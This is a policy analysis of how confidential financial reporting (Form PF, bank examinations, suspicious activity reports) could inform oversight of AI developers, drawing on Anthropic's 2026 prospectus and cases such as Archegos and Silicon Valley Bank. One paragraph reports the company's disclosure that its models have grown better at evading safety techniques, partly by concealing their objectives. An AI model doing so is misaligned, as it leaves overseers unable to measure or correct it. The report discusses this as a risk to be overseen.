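A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time must file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. The main figures come from Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*:

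| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributed its swing from profit to loss, a possible sign of financial strain, mainly to short-term computing, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. But its expenses also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

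The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, and is even less useful to a regulator. Most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. An official who treated large net losses as a warning sign would have been alerted because investors thought the company was doing well.

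Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Against that, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) adds that $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Two ratios put these sums in proportion:

total commitments ÷ annual revenue at the third-quarter rate = 895.4 ÷ 68 ≈ 13 years

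available funds ÷ commitments due within a year = 146.6 ÷ 70 ≈ 2.1

On these figures, Anthropic was in no danger of running out of money soon. Its available funds covered the next year's commitments twice over, without counting new revenue, and it raised a further $81.3 billion by selling shares later in November. Its ability to meet later commitments depends on growth. If the other $825 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $83 billion a year, more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

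For a safety regulator, I-can't-pay-the-bills distress is therefore the wrong thing to look for in this filing.

Anthropic is under pressure to keep growing. It would find it expensive to hold back a model or slow its research for a year, because it would still have to make its payments while rivals took its customers.

Computing power may also stay scarce. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. If that spending kept quadrupling each year, the next four quarters would cost about $102 billion, above the $70 billion already committed. Anthropic would have to sign more long-term deals, buy more short-term computing power, which is expensive, or do less. Long-term deals relieve the shortage but add to the fixed payments, so one sign of strain can improve as another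 gets worse.

The accounts leave out most of the information about how finances affect safety. A regulator could not learn from them how long Anthropic tested its latest internal model, whether staff were using it before the tests ended, or whether a tight computing budget had delayed any security work. The accounts are also slow to reflect strain. If strain had begun in early July, it would first have affected figures that Anthropic published four months later, and only as part of a quarterly total.

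### What listed and private developers disclose

Five of the large American AI developers are now publicly traded or belong to a company that is. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, but its president said in early November that it expects to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

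A private company can keep its accounts confidential even after it has begun to list. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, but the public did not see the contents until almost five months later. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company does not have to publish the drafts until 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. OpenAI submitted a draft in June, AP (2026) reported. The SEC has therefore had a draft of OpenAI's prospectus for months, but the agency's job is to protect investors.

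Outsiders can work out some of a private developer's financial position. Much of the August news about OpenAI's finances came from what its finance chief told staff. Publicly listed suppliers and shareholders must also describe their own large contracts and investments. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, all before its prospectus was public. Such filings can reveal a large computing contract, but they are unlikely to show how much cash the developer has left.

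A stock market listing helps outsiders spot strain less when AI is one part of a larger business. Alphabet's advertising income can cover an AI unit's losses, and strain inside the unit may never show in the group's totals. Fortune reported that the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook in the autumn. That is a public sign of worry about Meta's debts, but it reveals little about conditions in its AI laboratory.

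Listed companies must also describe the risks to their business. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's original prospectus, and Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such existential extremes. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It warned that, because the models increasingly do its research, including safety research, their misbehaviour inside the company could introduce flaws into future models.

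These are unusually direct statements about internal deployment, and a regulator should read them. But they describe what might happen, and companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they can't be used to tell a bad quarter from a good one. The State of AI makes the more basic criticism that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. A company must tell investors what could materially affect the value of their shares, but it may not have to disclose a skipped test that endangers other people until something goes wrong. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors.

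### Whether a poorer developer is a safer one

A shortage of money could also make a developer less dangerous. Training frontier models and running experiments on them takes enormous computing power, so a company that can't pay for it will improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. A shortage of money might provide some of that time without any new law.

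How much time depends on how far research relies on computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Halving the computing while keeping the same labour would then cut the pace to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its previous level. If AI does most of the labour on the same chips, halving the computing reduces labour too, and the pace could fall by nearly half. The exponents are assumptions, and researchers disagree about how much limited computing would slow progress. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, sees a chance that computing limits would not slow AI-driven software progress until its late stages, whereas Epoch AI expects it to stall if researchers need more computing to use more labour.

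Slower progress also helps only if safety work continues. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that when a developer moves computing from capability research to safety research, safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but the developer spends longer exposed to the risks at each level. A company short of money may do the opposite and cut safety research first, because that work doesn't bring in customers or better models. One company's shortage also doesn't slow its rivals, who can hire the staff it lays off.

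A shortage of money most plausibly reduces risk when it affects the whole industry before anyone has built a very dangerous model. It is less likely to help when a single developer already has such a model, because the model stays just as capable after the budget for guarding it shrinks. A regulator could distinguish these effects by tracking both total research computing and the amount used for safety and security. If the total falls while the amount for safety and security holds steady, the shortage is probably slowing development. If only the amount for safety and security falls, that would justify an inspection.

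## How confidential reporting works in finance

An AI developer would not want its rivals to see the testing and security figures that it leaves out of its published accounts. Financial regulators have a similar problem with hedge funds, which publish almost nothing about their trades even though the collapse of a large fund can hurt the banks that lent to it. US authorities therefore require the funds' managers to file confidential reports, which the authorities may not publish in identifiable form.

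The main example is Form PF, which investment advisers file about the private funds they manage. A private fund avoids the rules for ordinary investment companies by not offering its shares to the public and limiting who can own them, for instance to 100 people. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted regulators to be able to see risks building up in these funds. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it required the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, to create a report. They had to consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system.

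The CFTC and SEC adopted Form PF in 2011. Congress had listed the main subjects, including borrowing, trading positions and exposure to trading partners, and left the agencies to write the questions. According to the agencies' *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), the gross assets that advisers report on the form grew from $8 trillion in 2013 to over $25 trillion in early 2025.

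### Who files, and what they report

The instructions to the SEC's *Form PF* apply to advisers that are registered with the SEC and that, together with related firms, had at least $150 million in private funds at the end of their last financial year. Bigger advisers report more:

| Adviser | Size at which the duty starts | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| Any registered adviser to private funds | $150 million in private funds | A basic report every year |
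| Large private equity adviser | $2 billion in private equity funds | Extra detail every year |
| Large liquidity fund adviser | $1 billion in liquidity and money market funds | A fuller report every quarter |
| Large hedge fund adviser | $1.5 billion in hedge funds | A fuller report every quarter, plus reports of certain events |

For example, an adviser might run one hedge fund with $1 billion from investors and $2 billion in borrowed money. The size test counts assets without subtracting debts, so this adviser manages $3 billion and is a large hedge fund adviser. The fund is also a "qualifying" hedge fund, because its net assets are above $500 million, and the adviser must report on it in detail.

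The fund's main weakness is its borrowing. If its $3 billion of investments fell 10 percent, it would lose $300 million, or 30 percent of the investors' money. The adviser reports the fund's total borrowing on Form PF and names each creditor to which the fund owes at least 5 percent of its net assets, here $50 million. The adviser also reports how much the fund has invested in each type of asset and what share of its investments it could sell within set periods. An official can compare those periods with how soon lenders and investors could demand their money back. A fund that needs three months to sell its investments but must repay its lenders within a week could fail even if the investments are sound.

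Because every adviser fills in the same fields, officials can also add up the answers and spot problems that no single adviser could. For example, forty funds that each owe a bank $50 million and hold the same falling asset might threaten the bank, though one such fund would not.

The form is slow, however. A large hedge fund adviser has 60 days after the end of a quarter to file, so if its fund made a reckless trade at the start of January, the SEC might not hear of it until 30 May. Smaller advisers have 120 days after the end of the year, so a report on the same trade could take 16 months.

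### Who can read a report

The adviser files electronically through the Private Fund Reporting Depository. The SEC and CFTC use the data in their own work, and the SEC must share it with the Oversight Council when the council needs it to assess risks to the financial system. The Federal Reserve also uses it for research, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2024).

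Section 204(b) of the Investment Advisers Act protects the reports from disclosure. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain one. Congress can see a report if it agrees to keep it confidential. Other federal agencies can request one if they need it for their own duties, and they must also keep it confidential. The SEC must also obey a federal court's order to disclose a report in a case that the SEC or the US government has brought. This exception doesn't cover lawsuits by competitors or investors.

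SEC staff publish totals from the confidential filings as quarterly statistics, and advisers give basic information about themselves and their funds in a separate public filing, Form ADV. Outsiders can therefore find out that a fund exists and who runs it, but not what it owes or to whom.

Although Form PF is confidential, the SEC uses it in examinations and investigations of advisers. Industry groups objected to this in 2022, arguing that Congress had meant the form for monitoring risks to the financial system and that the SEC was turning it into an enforcement tool. An adviser that expects its answers to be used against it has a reason to reveal as little as the form requires. But if the SEC could never act on the answers, an adviser would face no penalty for a false one.

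### Event reports and the 72-hour deadline

A quarterly report is of little use when a fund is collapsing this week. The SEC (2023) therefore added event reports, which large hedge fund advisers have had to file since December 2023 when something goes badly wrong at a qualifying fund. Several triggers involve margin, the cash or securities that a fund hands to its lenders and trading partners as security:

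| Event | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| Investment losses | At least 20% of the fund's value within 10 business days |
| Higher margin | An increase of at least 20% of the fund's average value within 10 business days |
| Failure to meet a demand for margin | Any amount |
| A trading partner's failure to pay the fund | More than 5% of the fund's value |
| Loss of a prime broker, the firm that finances the fund and handles its trades | The broker ends or materially restricts the relationship, or they part after certain breaches of contract |
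| Breakdown of critical operations, such as trading or valuation | A "significant" disruption |
| Withdrawal requests | More than 50% of net assets |
| Failure to pay investors who withdraw | The fund cannot pay, or suspends withdrawals for more than five business days in a row |

The adviser must report as soon as practicable, and at most 72 hours after the event or after it reasonably believes the event has occurred. The SEC first proposed a deadline of one business day. Advisers complained that filing that fast during a crisis would lead to mistakes, and another commenter pointed out that weekends and holidays could delay a deadline set in business days. The 72-hour deadline gives advisers more time and keeps running through weekends and holidays.

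To test for an investment loss, the adviser links the fund's daily returns, r, over the last ten business days:

10-day return = (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + r₁₀) − 1

Suppose the $1 billion fund starts losing 2 percent of its value every business day, beginning on a Monday. With so much borrowing, its investments need to fall by only about two-thirds of a percent to cause the first day's loss. After two weeks the return is 0.98¹⁰ − 1, or −18.3 percent, and the adviser doesn't have to report. On the third Monday the fund loses 5 percent. The first day now drops out of the calculation, and the return becomes

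0.98⁹ × 0.95 − 1 = −20.8%

which crosses the line. If the adviser works this out at six that evening, it has until six on Thursday to file. It reports the dates, the return of −20.8 percent and the loss in dollars, about $204 million. The SEC has then heard of the trouble within 17 days of the first loss. If the losses had begun in January, the quarterly report could have taken until the end of May.

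A steadier loss would not set off this trigger. If the fund kept losing exactly 2 percent a day, its ten-day return would stay at −18.3 percent, even as it lost half its value in seven weeks. The fund would probably set off another trigger before then, because its lenders would demand more margin or its investors would try to withdraw their money. This is a good reason to have several triggers that measure different things.

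The SEC's 20 percent figure had precedents in the triggers that lenders and trading partners often write into their contracts with funds. These typically apply to a fall of 10 to 25 percent over 30 days, so many advisers already had systems to detect one. The SEC also lets advisers use their own daily estimates of a fund's value. It originally planned to use the net asset value from the last Form PF filing, which could be more than 60 days old.

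The SEC considered a trigger that would have made advisers report when a fund's freely available cash fell by more than 20 percent of its net assets within ten business days. Moving a lot of cash into safe government bonds would have required a report, and the industry warned that some funds would have to file 30 to 70 a year. The SEC still thought cash levels could indicate a fund's health, but it dropped the trigger because it could find no single threshold that worked for funds with different strategies.

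One commenter objected that banks and brokers could more easily tell the SEC when a fund failed to meet a margin call. The SEC replied that each of them may see only part of the fund's position. Another commenter wanted advisers to report a margin default only after receiving written notice of it, which would have been a clearer test. The SEC refused because funds and their lenders might then avoid putting such notices in writing.

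### The form in late 2026

The agencies that agreed to expand Form PF are now proposing to cut it, before anyone has had to use the expanded version.

The expansion, adopted in February 2024, was partly meant to make answers comparable. Many private funds consist of several "feeder" funds that collect money and pass it to one "master" fund. Some advisers had reported such a group as a single fund and others each part separately, which made groups hard to compare and could hide the risks in one part. The 2024 amendments require separate reports for most of the parts, and more detail on borrowing, trading partners and investments.

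Advisers were supposed to start using the new version of Form PF on 12 March 2025. The CFTC and SEC postponed the date to June 2025, then to October 2025, then to October 2026. On 31 August 2026, *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) postponed it again, to 1 July 2027. Until then, advisers can keep filing the old version, which includes the event reports. The agencies concede that they will not have the new information if something serious happens in the markets in the meantime.

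FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reports that Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, had objected to the third delay. She thought the agencies were delaying the amendments "indefinitely" so that they could undo them before anyone had to comply. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has said that earlier amendments put heavy burdens on advisers, often without a matching benefit to regulators (quoted in Orrick, 2026). The industry complained about specific requirements in the 2024 amendments. An adviser whose fund buys shares in an index fund may have to work out its exposure to hundreds of underlying investments, and it must sort its hedge funds' holdings into more than a thousand industry codes.

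In April 2026 the agencies proposed removing many of these requirements and raising the size thresholds. An adviser would have to file only if it had $1 billion in private funds, up from $150 million. That would exempt 43 percent of current filers, but the form would still cover 94 percent of private fund assets, down from 96 percent. The threshold for a large hedge fund adviser would rise from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. This would cut the number of such advisers by 65 percent and the share of hedge fund assets in quarterly reports from 92 to 81 percent. According to Chmiel (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*, about 1,700 advisers would stop filing and 390 hedge fund managers would report once a year.

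The adviser in the example would be one of the 390 or so. Its fund could lose a fifth of its value in January, and the SEC might not learn of it from Form PF until the end of April the following year. The change is easy to defend if only very large firms can endanger the financial system, but less so if many medium-sized funds hold the same investments. The CFTC and SEC acknowledge that too high a threshold could make them miss new trends.

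The proposal would also end the event reports for funds that fail to meet a margin call and for funds that can't pay investors who withdraw. In the earlier debate, some of the critics had singled out these two events as most worth reporting. A fund that suspended withdrawals for more than five business days would still have to report it.

The agencies took comments until 23 June 2026 and have not announced a decision. AIMA, the hedge fund industry's trade association, expects the new rules before the end of June 2027 (*Form PF Compliance Date Extended for 4th Time*, 2026). The agencies proposed giving advisers another 12 months to comply.

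### Daily data and resident examiners at large banks

Large banks report far more to their supervisors than hedge funds do. The largest US banks send the Federal Reserve a confidential report on their liquidity every business day. It lists the cash they expect to receive and pay out, by date, and the assets they could use to raise more. Large banks also regularly submit data on individual loans for the Federal Reserve's stress tests.

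Daily data make event triggers less important. Supervisors who see the same figures every day can notice that deposits are leaving unusually fast, even if nobody thought to set a threshold. But daily reports are expensive to produce, and they help only if somebody checks them every day and knows what a normal day looks like.

Supervisors also examine banks in person. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has traditionally kept resident examiners at the biggest ones. These government employees work on a single bank all year, reading its internal reports and questioning its staff. Federal law lets them look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They can check whether the figures in a report match the bank's own records and ask about problems that the report has no field for.

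Both the bank and the government must keep this work confidential. An examination report remains the supervisor's property, and the bank generally may not publish it, even to advertise a good result or reassure nervous depositors. Federal law also lets a bank show its supervisor legally privileged documents, such as its lawyers' advice, without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. Without that rule, a bank's lawyers would have good reason to keep the most revealing documents from examiners.

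### Suspicious activity reports

In the reports discussed so far, hedge fund advisers and banks describe their own business. Banks also file suspicious activity reports, in which they tell the government about a customer. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, US banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, and police and other investigators can search them.

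A bank must file a report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, is designed to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days from when it first detects the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report, and the customer can't successfully sue the bank for making it.

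This trigger depends on judgment, but a separate rule requires banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000, even if it looks innocent. Each rule covers cases the other misses. For example, a criminal who knows the $10,000 limit can make five deposits of $9,000, but a bank clerk who notices the pattern must report it as suspicious. The weakness of relying on suspicion is that banks have a strong incentive to file when in doubt and leave investigators to sort through the reports, because authorities punish banks for missing a crime but rarely for reporting an honest customer.

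An AI authority could borrow this design for firms that know something about a developer or its customers. For example, a cloud company that rents out chips can see when a customer suddenly starts using a large number of them, and that customer may be a developer that has told the authorities nothing.

### The choices any reporting regime has to make

Anyone who designs a system of confidential reports has to settle the same seven matters, and can get each of them wrong:

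| Choice | What the authority has to decide | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which firms report, and how to measure their size | A small firm with a dangerous business never files |
| Schedule | How often firms report, and how soon after the period ends | The risk has changed by the time anyone reads about it |
| Event trigger | Which changes require an immediate report | False alarms bury the real ones, or a steady decline never crosses the line |
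| Standard fields | How firms must define and calculate each answer | Officials can't compare firms or add their answers up |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report and who else may see it | The report goes to people who can't understand it or have no power to act |
| Secrecy | Who must keep the report confidential, and with what exceptions | Firms fear leaks and write as little as they can, or officials ignore a warning and nobody finds out |
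| Power to check | Which records and people officials can examine | Firms leave things out and get away with it |

Some of these choices would be easier for AI than for finance. There are thousands of private fund advisers but only a handful of frontier developers, so an authority could require full reports from every developer and still read them all properly. It wouldn't need to weigh coverage against the number of filers, as the SEC and CFTC are doing now.

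Event triggers would be much harder to define for AI developers. A hedge fund already calculates or can estimate its value every day, everyone agrees that a 20 percent loss is bad, and the SEC could copy a figure that lenders were using. AI developers have no such shared number, and each company writes its own early warning thresholds. Incidents are easier to define, and AI laws already set deadlines for reporting some of them.

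Standard fields would be difficult for the same reason. Unlike a dollar of debt, which is comparable across funds, a given pretraining loss doesn't mean the same thing at every developer. Even if an authority compared each company only with its own past, the company would still need to calculate the figure the same way each time and declare any change.

The choice of recipient matters when a report could concern several agencies. The SEC can understand a hedge fund's losses and has the power to investigate them. If a developer reported that its unreleased model could break a widely used cipher, a financial regulator would not know what to do with the report, and a code-breaking agency might be tempted to keep the discovery for its own use.

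## What confidential financial reporting has caught and missed

A confidential report prevents harm only if somebody has the data, the data reach an authority, an official understands them, and the authority acts in time. Finance offers examples of failure at every one of these points:

| Case | Did the data exist? | Did an authority have them? | Did anyone understand them in time? | Did anyone act in time? |
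|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021 | Yes, in pieces at several banks | Not through Form PF | Some staff at one bank did | No |
| Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| The market for US government debt in March 2020 | Yes | Yes, after a delay | The main studies came over a year later | The Federal Reserve did, without those studies |
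| Suspicious activity reports | Yes | Yes, millions a year | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The first three cases probably make confidential reporting look worse than it is. A collapse leads to a public inquiry, but supervisors who talk a bank out of a bad decision usually can't tell anyone.

### Archegos

Bill Hwang's hedge fund, Tiger Asia, settled insider-trading allegations with the SEC and pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. It then returned its outside investors' money and became Archegos, a family office, which invests a family's own wealth. Family offices don't have to register with the SEC as investment advisers, so Archegos never had to file Form PF. By December 2020 it had net assets of $9.8 billion, more than six times the size at which a hedge fund adviser must file it every quarter.

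Archegos made most of its bets through swaps. It put up margin, a bank bought the shares, and Archegos collected the gains or paid the losses. Because the banks owned the shares, public records of large shareholders didn't show how much Archegos had at stake.

In the week of 22 March 2021, several of Archegos's biggest holdings fell sharply. ViacomCBS lost 6.7 percent on the Monday, and Tencent Music lost 20 percent on the Wednesday. That evening Archegos admitted that it couldn't meet the next day's margin calls, and by Friday it was in default. Hetzner (2021) reported that its banks lost about $10 billion in total, just over half of it at Credit Suisse.

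The banks learned the full size of the problem only on the Thursday evening, when Archegos told them all on one call that it had $120 billion of positions and just $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse's share was about $20 billion in early March, roughly a sixth of that total. Before the call, each bank could see only its own trades with Archegos and whatever Archegos chose to tell it about the rest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had warned of this gap 13 years earlier (Hamilton 2008).

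But Credit Suisse could see that it was in danger without knowing the total. According to the *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors commissioned, Credit Suisse set a limit of $250 million on its estimated loss from Archegos in a market crash. The estimate reached $828 million in July 2020, and Archegos stayed over the limit almost every week until it failed. In September the bank replaced its "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with a milder one called "Bad Week". The estimate was still nearly double the limit, and in early 2021 the bank doubled the limit.

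Some staff understood what was happening. A credit analyst complained in 2020 that a salesperson was running the team meant to control the risk. In early 2021 he worried that Archegos held the same shares at other banks, so a demand for margin from one of them could force it to sell everywhere. He was right, but his superiors were afraid of losing the client. The bank had already cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from about 20 percent to 7.5 percent in 2019, after Archegos said that a competitor charged less. When credit staff proposed asking for another $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". A senior committee discussed Archegos on 8 March and decided to request $250 million if talks on a new margin system stalled. Over the next two weeks the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of spare margin it had been holding. The head of the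 investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March.

The directors' committee thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its positions, but it still concluded that the bank's staff had all the information they needed.

If Archegos had been a large hedge fund adviser, its Form PF for the end of 2020 would have been due on 1 March 2021, three weeks before the collapse. An official could have seen its total borrowing and the names of its main lenders, which was more than any one bank knew. The event reports that the SEC introduced later would not have helped much. Archegos failed to meet its margin calls on 25 March, so a report due within 72 hours could have arrived as late as 28 March, after the banks had started selling.

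### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mostly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors began to withdraw. The bank had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review that is unusually hard on its own staff. The supervisors had been recording problems for more than a year:

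| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about how the bank manages its cash |
| May 2022 | They issue three more and tell the bank that its risk management "is not effective" |
| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly fails its own tests of whether it could survive a run |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since 2017, but still rate its liquidity satisfactory |
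| November 2022 | They tell the bank that its interest-rate simulations "are not reliable" |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Some of the earlier reporting had worked, at least on paper, since Federal Reserve supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019 and must have closed at least 23. But they spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have made the bank's directors fix the underlying problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

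The delay came partly from the bank's growth. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it into a category with stricter rules and a supervisory team of about 20 people instead of 8. The new team needed time to learn about the bank and had inherited good ratings from the old one. When it found serious weaknesses in November 2021, staff questioned whether they could reasonably change a rating from July. In its review, the Federal Reserve also blames a culture of seeking consensus and collecting more evidence, and a policy shift towards less assertive supervision.

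The standard numbers were also misleading. Supervisors often judged banks of SVB's earlier size by their ratio of core deposits to total assets. SVB did well on this measure, even though much of the money was in large, uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw it at any moment. When one of the bank's own measures exceeded its limit in April 2022, managers changed the assumptions about how long depositors would stay. Credit Suisse had done much the same when it switched scenarios. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended teaching supervisors to weigh future risks as well as current financial indicators.

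SVB collapsed faster than any reporting schedule allowed for. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008, or about $1.2 billion a day. SVB lost more than 30 times that daily amount on 9 March 2023, and its managers expected another $100 billion to go the next morning. Better data that day wouldn't have saved the bank, and the useful warnings came in 2021 and 2022.

### The Treasury market in March 2020

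Investors usually buy US government bonds (Treasuries) when they are frightened. When the pandemic reached the United States in March 2020, many sold them instead to raise cash, and the market nearly stopped working. Hedge funds were among the sellers. Many had bought Treasuries and sold futures on them because the futures were slightly overpriced. The profit on each bond was tiny, so the funds borrowed heavily to buy many of them. At its height, this trade made up as much as half of hedge funds' Treasury positions, according to a study by the Treasury Department's Office of Financial Research (abstract in Finadium's *OFR*).

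Large hedge funds report their Treasury positions on Form PF. Banegas, Monin and Petrasek (2021), in *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings*, found from these filings that the positions doubled between early 2018 and February 2020, to $1.45 trillion of bets on rising prices and $0.94 trillion of bets on falling ones. Funds had to file their figures for the end of 2019 by 29 February 2020, so regulators should have had data on most of the build-up before the Treasury market turmoil of March 2020.

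It took much longer to work out what the funds did in the crisis. In December 2020, Tooze (2020) quoted the Federal Reserve's view that the evidence for hedge fund selling as the main cause "remains weak". The fullest account came in June 2021, 15 months after the event. *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2021) found that the average fund trading Treasuries lost 7 percent in March 2020 and cut its positions by close to 20 percent. If the same cut applied to the whole $2.4 trillion, the funds cut nearly half a trillion dollars of positions in a month. *Hedge Funds and Treasury Market Price Impact* (Alquist and Yamarthy, 2022), published in August 2022, used Form PF to study the wider question of how hedge funds move Treasury prices.

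Some of the delay is normal for research, and officials may have known more than they published. The Federal Reserve also calmed the market by buying huge quantities of bonds, which did not require knowing exactly who was selling. But Form PF could have revealed the problem in advance only if an analyst had added up the positions in 2019.

The studies' findings should also worry people who design event triggers. Lenders hadn't forced the funds out, since they hardly changed how much they lent or the security they demanded. A 2024 revision of *LTCM Redux?*, by Kruttli and colleagues, describes funds voluntarily cutting their trades and building up cash. Their average loss of 7 percent was far below the 20 percent that now requires an event report, so a typical fund would have had nothing to report, even though many funds retreating at once were helping to destabilise the world's most important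 bond market.

### Suspicious activity reports

Banks and other firms sent the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, about 13,000 a day. About 335,000 firms file these and related reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The review gives some partial figures for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use, but no overall figure.

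The FBI matched its investigations in five programmes, including financial crime and terrorism, to about 20,000 of the year's reports. That is 0.4 percent of the total, but it is only a minimum for the share that prove useful, because 464 agencies can search the database and many reports become useful years later. Data from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) better show how the reports help. Nearly 89 percent of the cases they opened in 2025 involved someone who appeared in a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. Only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a report, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report.

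So investigators mainly use the database to look up people they already suspect. It works well for that, and 2,795 people whom the FBI had linked to such reports were convicted during the year. It is much less useful as an early warning, although one in ten IRS investigations began with a report.

The best official audit of how confidential financial reports are used is GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), which covers the reports banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. It found that law enforcement had opened 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports from 2014 to 2023 in FinCEN's main system. Suspicious activity reports seem to get more attention. Firms reported over 900,000 cases a year of customers splitting up cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 threshold, and investigators opened reports of this kind more than 450,000 times a year, though that count would include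 some reports opened more than once.

The $10,000 limit for cash reports dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and a limit that high would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent. An authority that sets a fixed threshold in a fast-changing field should expect it to become similarly outdated within a few years.

It is also hard to tell whether this reporting works. About 13 percent of the agencies in the GAO's survey track their use of cash reports, and very few track results. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) relayed an earlier GAO finding that FinCEN gets little data from investigators on how they use the reports. In FinCEN's own user surveys, 91 percent of respondents call the data valuable, but the GAO has judged those surveys unreliable, and FinCEN itself warns about the low response rate.

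### Whether Form PF collects too much

Form PF has had less outside scrutiny, and no independent audit of how regulators use it seems to have been published. The closest thing is the SEC staff's thirteenth *Annual Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2025). The staff say that the form lets them monitor trends in private funds and coordinate with other regulators, and that it improved on the commercial data they had before. This is probably true, but the staff are evaluating their own use of the form.

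Two other judgments carry more weight because they go against the interests of the organizations that made them. AIMA represents firms that must file the form, yet in *The SEC's Form PF Data usage* it credited the data with helping regulators find outliers and emerging trends. In *Form PF Event Reporting for Large Hedge Fund Advisers*, the 2023 rule that introduced event reports, the SEC admitted to "significant information gaps" after almost a decade of filings.

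The industry mostly wants a shorter Form PF. The Managed Funds Association's *Recommendations for Revamping Form PF* (2025) complains that recent amendments nearly doubled the form's size and turned a tool for spotting threats to the financial system into a way of gathering information about private funds in general. Advisers prepare the form separately from their own risk management, so they spend money on it and learn nothing from it. The association also worries that hackers could steal the data.

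In *IAA Supports Form PF Proposal to Raise Filing Thresholds, Recommends Tailored Improvements* (2026), the Investment Adviser Association objects to separate reporting on parallel funds that hold nearly the same investments, because regulators would then have to recombine the reports to understand a single strategy. The association adds that the agencies have named no market event in which the old, combined reports hindered them.

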